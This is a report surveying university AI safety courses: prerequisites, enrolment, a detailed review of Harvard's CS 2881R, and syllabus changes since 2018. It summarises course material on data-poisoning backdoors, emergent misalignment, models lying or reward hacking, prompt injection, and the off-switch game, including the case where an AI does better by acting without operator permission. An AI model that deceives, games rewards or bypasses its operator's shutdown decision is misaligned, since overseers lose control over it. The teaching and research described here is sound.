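| Rose-Hulman CSSE 490 | Undergraduate | An earlier computing course, CSSE 230, or equivalent | First- and second-year students |
| Toronto MAT1510 | Graduate | None required; optional reading in advance | Students from non-member universities who cannot pay CAD$500 |
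| Harvard CS 2881R | Graduate | Undergraduate machine learning, Python | Applicants who do not win a place |
| Stanford MS&E338 | Technical audience | Graduate machine learning and a course on agents, both recommended | Most students of policy or philosophy |
| UMass CS 690S | Graduate | Programming, university mathematics and graduate machine learning, all recommended | In fall 2026, anyone outside computer science |
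| Oxford AI Safety and Alignment | Doctoral for the labs | Probability, optimisation, machine learning, Python | From the labs, anyone outside the AIMS programme |
| Northwestern COMP_SCI 496 | Doctoral | Not stated | Students outside the computer science doctorate who lack permission |

Courses without formal prerequisites differ in how much background students need. Niekum sets none, but he strongly recommends linear algebra, probability, multivariable calculus, machine learning and some reinforcement learning. His students write their programming assignments alone, so anyone without this background would soon struggle. In contrast, MIT's *C42 AI Alignment* seems to be for everyone. Students use political theory and computer science to study how people's values get into AI systems, including how democratic input could work. They do problem sets, short response papers and a research project,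 and take part in seminar discussions.

Some technical courses require proof of ability. Harvard students had to complete a homework assignment to apply, and Harvard University (2025) expected them to be able to train a basic neural network, as did Barez at Oxford. Such requirements let a teacher start with current research in the first week, but they also exclude many future AI policymakers, as well as undergraduates who have not yet taken machine learning and might have chosen the field if they had encountered it earlier.

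A technical course can also start at a lower level. At Amherst College, a liberal arts college in Massachusetts, Andrew Wu taught "Neural Safety Net" in fall 2025 with only one introductory course as a prerequisite. According to Amherst College's *Computer Science 227* (2025), students learn to state safety requirements in precise mathematical language, then use machine learning and automated reasoning to check and enforce them. The teacher has to spend time explaining methods that Barez or Niekum can assume students already know.

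Lamparth deals with mixed backgrounds by giving an optional lecture on machine learning in the first week and letting students choose a project that fits what they already know. A policy student can then follow the technical classes without competing with programmers in the final project.

### Class sizes

Very few teachers or universities publish enrolment figures. The Amherst and MIT courses, Stanford's MS&E 318 and a new seminar at Columbia bring the previous section's count of dedicated courses from 19 to 23. Enrolment is known for only two of these, the Columbia seminar and Barak's Harvard course.

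John Hewitt taught the Columbia seminar, on the interpretability and alignment of large language models, in spring 2026. It had 29 students and a limit of 30 (Columbia University, 2026). The university recorded the student count on 1 June, after spring classes had ended, so 29 should be close to the final number.

The largest known audience for a related course is in India. *Responsible & Safe AI Systems* (Kumaraguru, Ravindran and Rajkumar, 2024) reports 11,880 online learners for a twelve-week course under NPTEL, a national scheme for online university teaching. The course carries three credit points and is broader than a dedicated safety course, with several weeks on privacy, fairness, regulation and uses of AI in law, health care and education. Anyone could join for free, but those who wanted a certificate paid 1,000 rupees for a supervised exam at a test centre. Of the learners, 5,114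 (43%) registered for the exam. It made up 75% of the final score, and the best eight of twelve assignments made up the rest. Debates and supervised projects are very unlikely to have been feasible with three professors and so many learners.

For comparison, Stanford's CS 153, which covers frontier AI systems but is not a safety course, had room for 500 students in spring 2026 and still had a waiting list, according to The Stanford Daily's *500 and counting* (2026). Its teachers invite well-known industry figures, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company NVIDIA, and hope to prepare students for careers in a fast-changing field.

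| Course | Term | Enrolled students | Limit | Applications or waiting list | Auditors or online audience | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia COMS E6975 | Spring 2026 | 29 | 30 | Unknown | Unknown | Columbia University |
| Harvard CS 2881R | Fall 2025 | 65 | Unknown | 274 interest forms | Unknown | Harvard; *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* |
| Toronto MAT1510 | Fall 2026 | Unknown | 60 | Unknown | Auditors allowed if there is space; number unknown | Fields Institute |
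| NPTEL Responsible & Safe AI Systems (broader subject) | July–October 2024 | Number taking it for university credit unknown | None stated | 5,114 exam registrations | 11,880 online learners | Kumaraguru and colleagues |
| Stanford CS 153 (not a safety course) | Spring 2026 | Exact number unknown | 500 | Waiting list of unknown length | More than 230,000 views of the first lecture | The Stanford Daily |

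The two known enrolments, 29 and 65, are both from graduate courses at rich private universities, so they don't establish a typical size. They do suggest that a safety course can fill a seminar room, which some other specialised computer science classes at Columbia did not do that spring. Advanced Cryptography had 10 students for 40 places, and Machine Learning Security had 20 for 30. Ethical and Responsible AI, with 120 classroom places, had 113 students in the classroom and 31 more by video, about five times as many in total as Hewitt's seminar. But Hewitt's seminar was limited to 30, so its enrolment doesn't show how many students would have taken it if there had been more places.

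A course's format can also limit its size. Henderson's schedule had two debates in each of ten weeks, with up to five students per debate, which makes 100 places. Each student needed two places, so the seminar could have taken at most about 50 people without extra debates. With three students per debate, the limit would have been 30. The actual class may have been smaller than either figure.

Auditors hardly appear in the records. Lamparth asks them to contact him first so that the classroom does not fill up, which suggests that he expected a fair number. Online view counts are not a substitute for attendance figures, because one person can watch a lecture several times or leave after a minute. The 230,000 views of CS 153's first lecture do not show how many people finished the course. They are also weak evidence of demand for safety teaching, because viewers may have come for the famous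 speakers or for career advice.

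## Harvard's CS 2881R in detail

Boaz Barak's CS 2881R at Harvard has an unusually full public record. It includes the schedule, lecture videos, an account by head teaching assistant Roy Rinberg, many of the students' projects, and the official evaluation with students' written comments. Most of this material concerns the first run, in fall 2025.

### Getting a place

The course was open to students at Harvard and MIT, who can cross-register. Barak explained in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* that he capped the class partly to keep discussion effective and partly because computing power was limited. The 274 people who filled in the interest form received an invitation to a code repository with instructions for Homework Zero, due on 4 August, a month before the first class.

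Homework Zero was a replication assignment on emergent misalignment. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then gave malicious advice in conversations unrelated to code. Turner and colleagues later produced the same effect in much smaller models, using training data such as bad medical advice.

Applicants followed the second paper. Barak offered to reimburse each of them up to $40 for computing and warned that handing in the homework did not guarantee a place. According to Rinberg, the staff chose students based on homework score, interest and background. About a quarter of those who filled in the form ended up in the class. If some of them did not finish the homework, the acceptance rate among those who did must have been higher, but the number of submissions is not public.

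The homework was a reasonable test for a course built on replication. Applicants had to get unfamiliar research code running over the summer without a class to help them, an ability that is hard to judge from a transcript. The homework also favoured people who already had some experience and whose summer jobs left them enough time.

Harvard's official evaluation lists 65 students in the class, while Rinberg counted 69 when he sent out a separate survey. The difference might be due to cross-registered MIT students or people who left during the term, but neither explanation is confirmed.

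Rinberg estimated that about half the students were experienced undergraduates. The rest were graduate students, and perhaps a fifth of those were working towards doctorates, which would mean the graduate research seminar had only about seven doctoral students. Barak also had students from engineering and law.

Rinberg doubted that the course would have gone as well with undergraduates. The staff played down grades and relied on students to interpret sometimes vague instructions sensibly. But many of the students were already undergraduates, so the selection process probably mattered more than degree level. A university that copied the format but let anyone enrol might find the course much harder to run.

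### A week in the course

Jay and colleagues, three students in the class, described a week that began with reading, followed by Barak's lecture and a student's experiment. The class met once a week for two hours and 45 minutes.

Students did the reading on Perusall, a website where they could comment on a text and reply to one another. For the second class, on how companies train language models, Barak assigned five research papers and listed ten further resources. He read the comments to see what students found confusing or doubtful, and used them to plan later lectures. Not everyone left substantial comments. Rinberg described the reading as only lightly enforced, and one student warned that people start skimming when a week's reading exceeds 150 pages.

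Barak said in September that he was teaching most of the classes, but Rinberg recalled after the term that most lectures had relied heavily on guests. Some guests spoke by video. Barak had worried about this, but he found that the first remote session still worked as a discussion because the students were all in one room and he could carry the microphone to whoever wanted to speak.

Nearly every week, a group of about four students also gave a 15-minute talk on an experiment they had run on that week's topic. For the first class, Barak suggested testing whether emergent misalignment has a benign counterpart, by training a model on the answers of another model with a "good persona" and then checking its behaviour in other contexts. For the second, he suggested starting each prompt by telling the model that it was one of 10,000 notable people, and using reinforcement learning to find which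 names raised its scores on standard tests.

Barak had feared that groups would not have time to achieve anything, but by the end of September he was pleasantly surprised. He thought failed experiments were worth presenting too, because researchers usually hear only about the finished product and may learn more from dead ends. He also had trouble keeping to time. In the class on model specifications, students took much longer to write their own than he had planned, so he had to move that week's experiment to the next class.

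The experiments were optional and earned no credit, but Rinberg saw that students put a lot of work into them. He thought the idea was very good but needed more structure than any other part of the course. He suggested giving extra credit or letting an experiment replace the midterm assignment, and wanted the staff to explain more clearly what they expected of presenters. Students also published eleven posts on the forum LessWrong, which gave them something to show people outside Harvard.

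### From replication to research

For the midterm mini-project, each group chose one of five papers and reproduced a result from it with a small change of its own, such as different prompts or another model or dataset.

Rinberg said this suited the course because staff want assignments that are hard to do but easy to check, and they can quickly compare a student's graph with the main graph in the published paper. The change was meant to make students do more than point an AI coding tool at the original authors' code. He thought this was enough in 2025 but that AI tools might eventually make such assignments too easy. The course did not restrict those tools, and Barak encouraged students to use generative AI as much as they could, telling them to expect more ambitious assignments as a result.

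For the final project, students could either extend a replication, much as in the midterm assignment, or start on a research question that they might continue after the course. Staff judged the open-ended projects more on whether students had read the relevant literature, planned a sound evaluation and explained how the work could make AI safer. Most groups had two to four members.

Students received the assignment in early November. About two weeks later, every group had to meet a teaching assistant and write a one-page proposal. The rest of the class could read the proposals but mostly did not. Papers of five to ten pages, in the style of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, were due on 3 December, only about two weeks after the proposals. A week later, students brought printed posters to class.

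Rinberg counted about 23 final projects, and Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025) lists 19. Two groups worked on his suggestion of model fingerprinting, or identifying a language model from its answers alone. One collected responses from seven models to 4,410 prompts and trained a classifier that identified the right model 89% of the time. The other looked for a way to generate new test questions automatically, because a developer could train a model to recognise a fixed set.

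Another project was about backdoors, also known as Trojans. The students fine-tuned 175 copies of a small Llama model with different amounts of poisoned data. They estimated that the backdoor would work half the time once about 3.6% of the data was poisoned. Near that threshold, the same data produced a backdoor in some training runs but not in others.

Several groups found that published results were less robust than they first appeared. One group reproduced Anthropic's finding that a model can sometimes name a concept that researchers have inserted into its internal activity. A small open model did this 20% of the time, but its success depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The model was much better at judging how strongly the students had inserted the concept, with up to 70% accuracy. Another group tested persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that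 correspond to traits such as flattery, and found inconsistencies that make them harder to use for controlling behaviour.

Rinberg came to see this kind of checking as a good role for universities. He thought many AI safety papers just report that something was tried and worked, and that academics can find out when it stops working. The work also suits a term-long course, since students start with a method and a result to compare theirs with. Students had only about a month for these projects, so some of their own results might not hold up if checked the same way.

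### Money and staff time

The course offered about $50 per group for the mini-project and $500 for each final project, and most students used much less. If all 23 or so final projects had used the full amount, they would have cost about $11,500. Homework Zero could have cost up to $10,960, or 274 claims of $40, but it is very unlikely that everyone finished it and claimed the maximum. In the evaluation, one student thanked Barak for OpenAI credits and for the snacks and coffee at every lecture.

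Computing was therefore a modest expense for a university like Harvard. Staff time is harder to estimate, because Rinberg wrote only that he had spent "a lot of time" on the course.

Some of the staff's work can be estimated from his description. One round of half-hour meetings with 23 groups takes eleven and a half hours, and most groups met Rinberg because he was the teaching assistant most committed to AI safety. The final papers totaled an estimated 115 to 230 pages, and staff also had to mark posters and the midterm assignment. Rinberg also collected project ideas from other researchers, but only about five groups chose one. He was unsure whether the list had been worth the effort but decided he would probably do it again.

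Two students said the work was divided unevenly. One wrote that a single hardworking teaching assistant wrote the assignments while Barak and the others were "rather tuned-out", and the other wished that everyone except Rinberg had been more present. If they were right, a university planning a similar course should care more about finding one assistant who knows the field and has the time than about how many assistants it has.

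### The official evaluation

Harvard received 44 responses from the 65 students on its list, a rate of 68%. Many respondents skipped some questions, so the response rates for individual questions are lower. Most questions used a scale from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (excellent).

| Question | Answers (share of 65 students) | CS 2881R mean | Department mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course overall | 35 (54%) | 4.43 | 3.99 |
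| Course materials | 34 (52%) | 4.41 | 4.13 |
| Assignments | 32 (49%) | 4.19 | 3.79 |
| Feedback on work | 32 (49%) | 3.59 | 3.68 |
| Instructor overall | 29 (45%) | 4.55 | 4.40 |
| Instructor's accessibility outside class | 24 (37%) | 4.04 | 4.27 |
| Difficulty (3 = moderate) | 32 (49%) | 2.78 | Not published |
| Weekly hours outside class | 32 (49%) | 5.47 | Not published |

Of the 35 students who rated the course overall, 23 called it excellent and only one called it less than good. In their comments, students most often praised the guest speakers. One wrote that Barak had "assembled the avengers of guest speakers", and another found the economists and a session on content policy especially eye-opening. Students also liked the projects, which some called fun. A final-year undergraduate valued the chance to run experiments as an alignment researcher would.

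Students were much more divided about the feedback on their work. Twelve called it excellent, while nine rated it fair or unsatisfactory. One wrote that there was "barely any", whereas another appreciated detailed comments on the projects. Some groups probably got much more attention than others.

The workload was fairly light for a graduate course. Of the 32 students who answered, none found it very difficult and ten found it easy or very easy. One student reported an hour or two of work in most weeks, and 10 to 15 hours in total on projects and experiments. For comparison, undergraduates in "Sleep", a Harvard course with an old reputation for being easy, now report nearly four hours of work a week outside class, according to The Harvard Crimson's *More Work, Fewer Screens* (2026).

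### How much the scores can show

The overall score is good evidence that most students who answered liked the course. Its 0.44-point lead over the department is about three times the error expected from chance with 35 answers this varied. The 0.09-point shortfall on feedback is too small to distinguish from chance.

Thirty students did not rate the course overall. If they had rated it about 3.5 on average, halfway between "good" and "very good", the class's mean would have fallen to the department's. That is quite possible if disappointed students were less likely to fill in the form. But the department's mean also leaves out students who did not answer, so the comparison is unfair to other courses only if Barak's nonrespondents were unusually unhappy.

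A more serious weakness of the comparison is that Barak's students had done homework in the summer for a chance to take the course, and the staff had chosen them partly for their interest. Such students would probably rate many courses highly. Fourteen ticked a degree requirement as a reason for enrolling, but they still had to apply.

Satisfaction is also a poor measure of learning. Students may enjoy famous speakers and a light workload without learning much, and nobody published a test of what they knew before and after the course. The student projects are better evidence of skill because anyone can examine them, though it is hard to tell how much each member of a group contributed.

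In Harvard's evaluation, 18 of 32 students said the course had affected their plans for study or work "quite a bit" or "very much so", and one said it had had no effect. Some already wanted to work on safety, though, and one wrote that the course had strengthened this desire. Finding out how many went into the field would require a later survey.

### Complaints and the staff's replies

The most common complaint was about late or unclear instructions. One student had not known at the start of term that there would be a team project and already had another to do. A mini-project group was unsure how closely it had to reproduce a result and had to ask the staff close to the deadline. Another student complained that requirements and deadlines changed with less than a week's notice.

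The course page independently supports this complaint, since Barak had announced there that he would decide on the assignments and other requirements later. Students also had to follow the course across Slack, Perusall, Google Forms and Barak's website, and nothing was posted on Canvas, the university's usual teaching platform.

Rinberg largely accepted these points. He recommended starting final projects earlier and giving students the marking criteria sooner. He thought the course had worked despite the late criteria, because most students could infer what was expected of them. At least one group evidently could not infer this. He also wanted to enforce the reading slightly more strictly.

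Other students wanted more technical depth. They asked for problem sets, more on interpretability, and fuller coverage of the training methods from the second week. One had enjoyed Homework Zero and was surprised that the class itself had so much reading and so little coding. Another described the course as "Fake, but in an interesting way" and told future students to expect more talk about machine learning than new knowledge of it.

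In September, Barak had already worried that students learn less when a class becomes too philosophical and they don't get enough practice. But he thought weekly homework would be hard to set in a course with so many subjects, which he compared to a tasting menu, and he wasn't sure he wanted to change the range of subjects. Rinberg thought the number of assignments was right. Neither offered more technical work, which these students wanted most.

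Satisfying everyone in such a mixed class would be hard. One student thought the course used no real mathematics, while another thought readers needed strong mathematical ability to understand the papers. A student who came interested in bias and privacy found the technical view of safety eye-opening. Optional problem sets, which some students suggested in Rinberg's own survey, would help the more technical students without shutting out the others, but the staff would have to write and mark them.

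The harshest criticism came from a student who said the course took current industry work on safety "as gospel". The student considered much of that work speculative and full of problems, and wanted the whole class to argue about it, including with the guests. The student also objected to the room, where people sat at group tables and could not easily see one another, and to the posting of almost every class on YouTube, which the student thought would keep discussion from ever becoming too controversial.

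Nearly the same passage appears under two questions in the official report, with similar complaints under two more, so a quick reader could mistake one unhappy student for several. Of the 29 students who answered Harvard's question about expressing views on controversial topics, 27 felt comfortable doing so. Those who felt least comfortable may not have answered, but the figure makes it unlikely that the recordings silenced most of the class.

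Rinberg received 21 answers to his own survey and used ChatGPT to summarise them. According to the summary, only a small share of students thought recording discouraged frank discussion, but there was "a reasonably strong desire" for more time to question guests and challenge contested claims.

The student projects are the best answer to the "gospel" charge, because some groups tested industry findings and reported where they did not hold. But the groups did this largely outside class, and the student's complaint was about what happened in class when the person who had done the work was present. Barak's job at OpenAI makes critical discussion in class more important, and debates like Henderson's at Princeton would be one way to provide it.

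Rinberg called the criticisms "fairly mild and limited" and did not propose changing the recordings or adding time for debate. Barak had planned to write a longer review after the term but does not seem to have published one, so he may have replied to students only in private. One student thought Barak seemed "checked-out" from about halfway through the term and let the guests take over, while another called him the best lecturer they had ever had.

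### Changes in fall 2026

Barak taught the course again in fall 2026. Brown's and Lamparth's courses are also known to have returned a year later with the same teacher. Students applied through a registration form and again had to complete a Homework Zero, this time by 5 August, according to Barak's course page. As before, completing it did not guarantee a place.

In-person attendance was mandatory. Barak had already made attendance compulsory in 2025, when he planned 13 in-person lectures.

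The number of teaching fellows, Harvard's term for teaching assistants, rose from four in 2025 to seven in 2026. In 2025 there were 16 or 17 students per fellow. In a class of the same size, seven fellows would have nine or ten students each, which should allow more feedback on projects. But the size of the 2026 class is not public, and Barak may have needed more staff because he admitted more students.

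The course also moved to a different room and gained a Canvas page. Both changes match complaints in the evaluation, although Barak has not publicly linked them to it. It is unclear whether he announced the projects earlier or gave credit for the weekly experiments.

He continued to publish lecture videos despite the complaint about recording. Groups of students also wrote lecture notes, which Barak (2026) posted on his blog. The students who wrote the first six sets included second-year undergraduates and students taking a joint master's and business degree, so the class still had students from different levels and programs.

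## How the syllabi have changed

In 2018, Chad DeChant's students at Columbia read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and studied automated decisions about poor families, while Dorsa Sadigh's course at Stanford mostly covered cars, aircraft and robots. Neither course had a session on large language models (LLMs). By 2025, LLMs were the main subject of most courses with a detailed public syllabus, and teachers had replaced much of the reading.

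### Idealised agents in 2023 and 2024

Elad Hazan's fall 2023 seminar at Princeton covered AI risks, alignment methods, interpretability and game-theoretic approaches, according to Hazan's list of past courses. Game theory is the mathematics of situations where each party's best choice depends on what the others do, such as when an operator can correct an AI and the AI can anticipate the correction.

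Roger Grosse's winter 2024 course at Toronto spent roughly its first half on idealised models of powerful AI and its second half on practical methods for LLMs. Grosse pointed out that most present harms follow directly from what designers built a system to do. For instance, a company that analyses data on millions of consumers puts their privacy at risk. A general system could also be dangerous in areas its designers never thought to check, such as biotechnology or cyberwarfare, and it might pursue goals without human oversight. He thought such autonomy was plausible within a few years, but no such system existed yet for students to experiment on.

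In the meantime, they reasoned about idealised models. One was the optimal planner, which always chooses the action with the highest expected value. The expected value of an action *a* is the sum of P(s | a) × U(s) over all outcomes, where P(s | a) is the probability that *a* leads to outcome *s* and U(s) is the value of that outcome. Another was universal induction, a method of prediction that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express and gives shorter programs more weight. No real computer could carry it out in full, but mathematicians can prove things about it.

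A capable system modeled as an optimal planner might resist being shut down, because staying on has the higher expected value for most goals. The off-switch game, a reading in Stanford's undated course on aligning superintelligence, changes one assumption: the AI shares its operator's goal but is uncertain what that goal is.

Suppose this AI is considering an action worth U to the operator, and it thinks there is a 60% chance that U is 10 and a 40% chance that U is −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait. If the operator always allows good actions and stops harmful ones, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. In general, waiting for such an operator is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than max(E[U], 0), the value of the better of the other two options.

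The AI therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone, and students can work out how much that reason depends on the assumptions. An AI that is certain U is 10 gains nothing by waiting. If the operator makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, the value of waiting falls to 6 − 10*e*, so the AI does better by acting without permission when *e* is above 0.4.

Such models are appealing because they give precise results, but they describe systems that do not exist. This result applies to an AI that is trying to serve its operator and keeps explicit estimates of what the operator wants. Nobody knows how to extract such estimates from an LLM, if it has any, so the game cannot be used to predict whether a particular chatbot will accept being shut down. Grosse thought it unclear how well the idea of alignment fits LLMs, and treated this as a question for the class.

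In the second half, his students studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), interpretability, ways to keep a model harmless under attack, and scalable oversight. They also looked at combining LLMs with social choice theory so that a model could reflect the preferences of people who disagree.

### Experiments on current models in 2025

Peter Henderson's spring 2025 seminar at Princeton covered almost nothing about idealised agents. He spent three weeks on specification and robustness, five on assurance (checking that a system behaves as intended), and two on governance. Most of the suggested papers for the technical weeks report experiments on existing models.

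All nine suggested readings for the week on attacks date from 2023 or 2024. One is about whether models trained to refuse harmful requests still refuse when the user phrases the request in the past tense. The 18 suggested readings for the alignment week date from 2016 to 2024, and five are from before 2020. Henderson suggested 32 papers for interpretability, while in 2018 DeChant had assigned two for his class on explainability.

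In the week on scalable oversight, Grosse's students could ask in theory how people might supervise a system smarter than themselves. By the time of Henderson's course, students could read an experiment on the question. In this study of "weak-to-strong generalization", researchers use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one and measure how much of the stronger model's ability comes through. The weaker model stands in for people, so researchers can test the problem today, though its mistakes may differ from a person's. Another suggested paper found that RLHF can teach models to mislead the people who rate them.

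Boaz Barak's guest lecture that March was also empirical. He presented results showing that models withstand attacks better when they use more compute before answering, whereas more compute during pretraining had not helped.

The week on monitoring and control still included older engineering ideas. Several suggested papers were about control barrier functions, which are mathematical conditions that keep a robot or vehicle within safe limits. One newer paper applied a similar idea to chatbot conversations, steering them away from states in which an attacker could succeed over several messages.

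Yu-Xiang Wang's fall 2025 course at UC San Diego was even more practical. Of its 16 scheduled lectures, four were about attacks and harmful training data, and four were about detecting or marking AI output. One class included model collapse, where models get worse as they train on text or images that other models produced. In another, students played a game of spotting AI-generated pictures. A lecture on AI agents ended with students proposing agents of their own.

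Wang left existential risk until the sixth week. After his short lecture, an item called "AI Doomers vs Boomers" included a student talk arguing that the threat was real and coming quickly. He then asked students for their opinions "after learning how GenAI works". DeChant had put superintelligence in the second week and the technical papers in March. Wang's order lets students judge the argument by comparing it with systems they have built and attacked. But it could also make the danger seem remote, because the systems a class can attack are much weaker than those the argument is about.

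At Harvard that fall, Barak's weekly student experiments also dealt with current models. For the class on security, he suggested that a red team collect prompts that break a model's safety rules and a blue team test whether the model resisted better when it reasoned for longer. For the class on deception, students were to show how impossible tasks or conflicting objectives can lead a model to lie. Barak's students published posts tagged with the course name, including a test of whether agents under pressure hack rather than fail and a comparison of instructions for making a model safer.

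The final projects continued in this direction. One group in Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) studied subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's hidden trait, such as liking owls, from seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. Researchers had only recently discovered the effect and had no settled explanation for it.

Barak wrote in *Call for suggestions* that he also hoped to draw on other fields, including aviation safety, drug safety and nuclear arms control. Only software security clearly got a place on the schedule, and no session was devoted to aviation or drug safety. The security lecture covered SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a form and the program runs it. Prompt injection works on LLMs in much the same way, because the model may treat text in a web page or email as an instruction.

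### The range in 2026

Theory is still taught, as in Aaron Roth's fall 2026 course at the University of Pennsylvania, *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*. The course has five blocks of topics, from social choice to competition between AI systems. Many of its idealised models describe groups of people, markets and institutions, whereas Grosse's described a single powerful agent.

He begins by treating RLHF as a way of combining many people's preferences. Suppose three people compare three answers. From best to worst, the first ranks them ABC, the second BCA and the third CAB. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A standard reward model gives each answer a single score, and no set of scores can reproduce this cycle. Arrow's impossibility theorem, another topic in the block, generalises the problem by showing that no rule for combining people's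 rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions all at once.

The second block covers ways to train a model despite this. One is the maximal lottery, which picks an answer at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative would beat it on average in majority comparisons. In the example, it would pick each answer a third of the time. This is fair to the three raters, but a user might reasonably object to a chatbot whose answer to a serious question depends on a random draw.

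Roth then turns to prediction. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration matters for alignment because people often act on a model's predictions, and they can choose badly if its stated confidence is wrong. The fourth block covers oversight, including the off-switch game and debate, where two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge. In the last block, students ask whether competition between AI systems can produce good results for users even if no single system is fully aligned with them.

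Stanford's course on aligning superintelligence deliberately excludes conflicts between people's preferences, while Roth's course starts with them. Both courses nevertheless cover the off-switch game, debate and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Political theorists are also interested in conflicts between preferences. At MIT, students in C42 AI Alignment compare decisions by bureaucracies with decisions by AI, and ask how well technical methods capture people's considered judgments rather than their quick reactions.

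Yevgeny Liokumovich's mathematics course in Toronto has ten weeks of teaching before the project presentations. According to the Fields Institute, the first week covers how fast AI capabilities are growing and whether automated AI research could speed up that growth. Later weeks deal with LLM training, attacks, the geometry of a network's internal activity, and scalable oversight. The game theory week includes "open-source" games, in which programs can read one another's code before deciding whether to cooperate.

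The tenth week of Liokumovich's course covers goal-directed agents. Students learn why systems with very different goals might all seek power, and what would make a system corrigible, or open to correction. Similar material took up about half of Grosse's course at the same university two years earlier. Some of the difference may be because Liokumovich is a mathematician in another department, but he also had far more recent theory about neural networks to fit in.

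Harvard's fall 2026 course began with less theory and more about AI's effects on the world. After an introduction, Nicholas Carlini spoke on cyber capabilities, and then Barak taught the class on training and running LLMs. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo then covered recursive self-improvement. Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones gave the economics lecture, and John Schulman spoke on grading, reward hacking and alignment. Later sessions covered regulation, biosecurity and model welfare (whether AI systems have interests that people should take into account).

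### Sorting the sessions at Columbia and Harvard

The table counts sessions to compare 2018 and recent courses more exactly. It covers all 27 of DeChant's class meetings before the final presentations, as listed by Columbia University, and the 13 lectures that Barak scheduled for fall 2025. For fall 2026, it includes only the first six lectures, which have published notes.

Each session goes under one topic, based on its title. If a title names two topics, the first one counts. Sessions with no clear topic in the title go under general, except Harvard's "Capabilities vs. Safety", which goes under policy because Barak planned to discuss companies' scaling policies there.

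| Topic | Columbia 2018 | Harvard 2025 | Harvard 2026, first six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety, including LLM training and interpretability | 3 (11%) | 5 (38%) | 2 |
| Advanced AI and forecasts | 5 (19%) | 2 (15%) | 1 |
| Law, policy and company rules | 3 (11%) | 2 (15%) | 0 |
| Economy and work | 3 (11%) | 1 (8%) | 1 |
| Fairness, ethics and effects on individuals | 9 (33%) | 1 (8%) | 0 |
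| Cyberattacks, weapons and surveillance | 2 (7%) | 1 (8%) | 1 |
| General | 2 (7%) | 1 (8%) | 1 |
| Total | 27 | 13 | 6 |

The two full courses had similar class time, about 34 hours at Columbia and 36 at Harvard. Technical safety took under four hours at Columbia and nearly fourteen at Harvard. Fairness, ethics and effects on individuals took about eleven hours at Columbia and under three at Harvard.

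Some of these classifications are debatable. Moving "Capabilities vs. Safety" to technical safety would raise Harvard's technical share to 46%, while treating the class on LLM training as background would lower it to 31%. Either figure is far above Columbia's. The session on emotional reliance and persuasion is harder to classify because its listed topics are regulation, standards and audits. If it were counted as policy, Harvard would have no session on ethics or effects on individuals.

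DeChant and Barak gave advanced AI a similar share of their courses but taught it very differently. DeChant's students spent two weeks on Bostrom's philosophical argument. Barak's readings on recursive self-improvement included economic models of growth under automation and an interactive simulator in which students could change the assumptions about how quickly AI takes off. He also listed two essays by Julian Schrittwieser, one from 2020 against the idea of a singularity and one from 2025 titled "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again".

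Two courses can show how two teachers divided a similar number of hours, but they cannot represent a whole field. DeChant gave a third of his course to ethics and fairness, which is unsurprising given its title, "AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy". Barak wanted his course to be about 80% technical. By the table's count, his schedule fell far short of that, although many sessions on other topics came with a technical experiment.

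Starting the comparison from a different 2018 course would reverse the main result. In Sadigh's Stanford seminar, six of the eight talks (75%) were technical, roughly twice the share in Barak's later course. The tally is therefore not good evidence that safety teaching as a whole became more technical.

### Comparisons within one university

Comparing courses at the same university removes some of these differences. Harvard offers the cleanest comparison because Barak taught both years. He kept LLM training, recursive self-improvement, economics and reward hacking, but moved self-improvement from the sixth lecture to the fourth and economics from the ninth to the fifth.

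Carlini spoke both years. His 2025 session with Keri Warr covered attacks on AI models and ways to defend those models. The 2026 title, "Cyber Capabilities", emphasizes what AI models can do to other systems. The economics class also changed perspective from 2025, when its only guest was OpenAI's chief economist.

These changes suggest that Barak thought the effects of powerful AI had become more urgent, but the new order could also reflect when guests were available, since four of the first six lectures in 2026 had outside speakers. Comparing the two versions also can't test the change since 2018, because they are only a year apart, and both came after ChatGPT and focused on LLMs.

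Princeton's seminars, taught by Hazan in 2023 and Henderson in 2025, began about sixteen months apart. Henderson's schedule included all four subjects from Hazan's description, but game theory had a smaller part. It appeared mainly in a week on systems with several agents, where one suggested reading took a game-theoretic approach to alignment. Henderson also had sessions on red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), legal liability and economic effects. Hazan may have covered some of these too, since his description is only a line long.

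Stanford's CS 120 changed less, at least in its opening sessions. Max Lamparth's first four sessions had the same titles in 2024 and 2025, from "What Does Safe AI Mean Anyways?" to "Encoding Human Preferences in AI". An introductory course can keep the same opening for years because newcomers need the same definitions. Lamparth could bring in recent work through guest sessions, including one on AI and mental health in 2025.

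Stanford's CS 521 is the only course that can be compared with its own earlier versions as far back as 2018. It covered LLMs by 2022, but robots and vehicles still took up much of its 2023 schedule. The shift towards LLMs was therefore real, but slower and less complete in this seminar than the Columbia and Harvard courses suggest. It is much less certain that courses moved away from ethics, because the evidence is mostly a comparison with one unusually broad course.

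### Readings that lasted

Few readings from 2018 are still in use, and not all of those are technical. The table gives examples that appear in at least two courses. Stanford's MS&E338 is the undated course on aligning superintelligence.

| Reading | Main idea | Courses |
|---|---|---|
| "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) | Researchers can already work on practical problems such as reward hacking | Columbia 2018; Queens College 2023 |
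| "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) | An AI helps a person pursue goals that only the person knows at first | Columbia 2018; Princeton 2025; Stanford MS&E338; Penn 2026, as a topic |
| "The Off-Switch Game" (2017) | An AI that is unsure what its operator wants can have a reason to accept shutdown | Stanford MS&E338; Penn 2026, as a topic |
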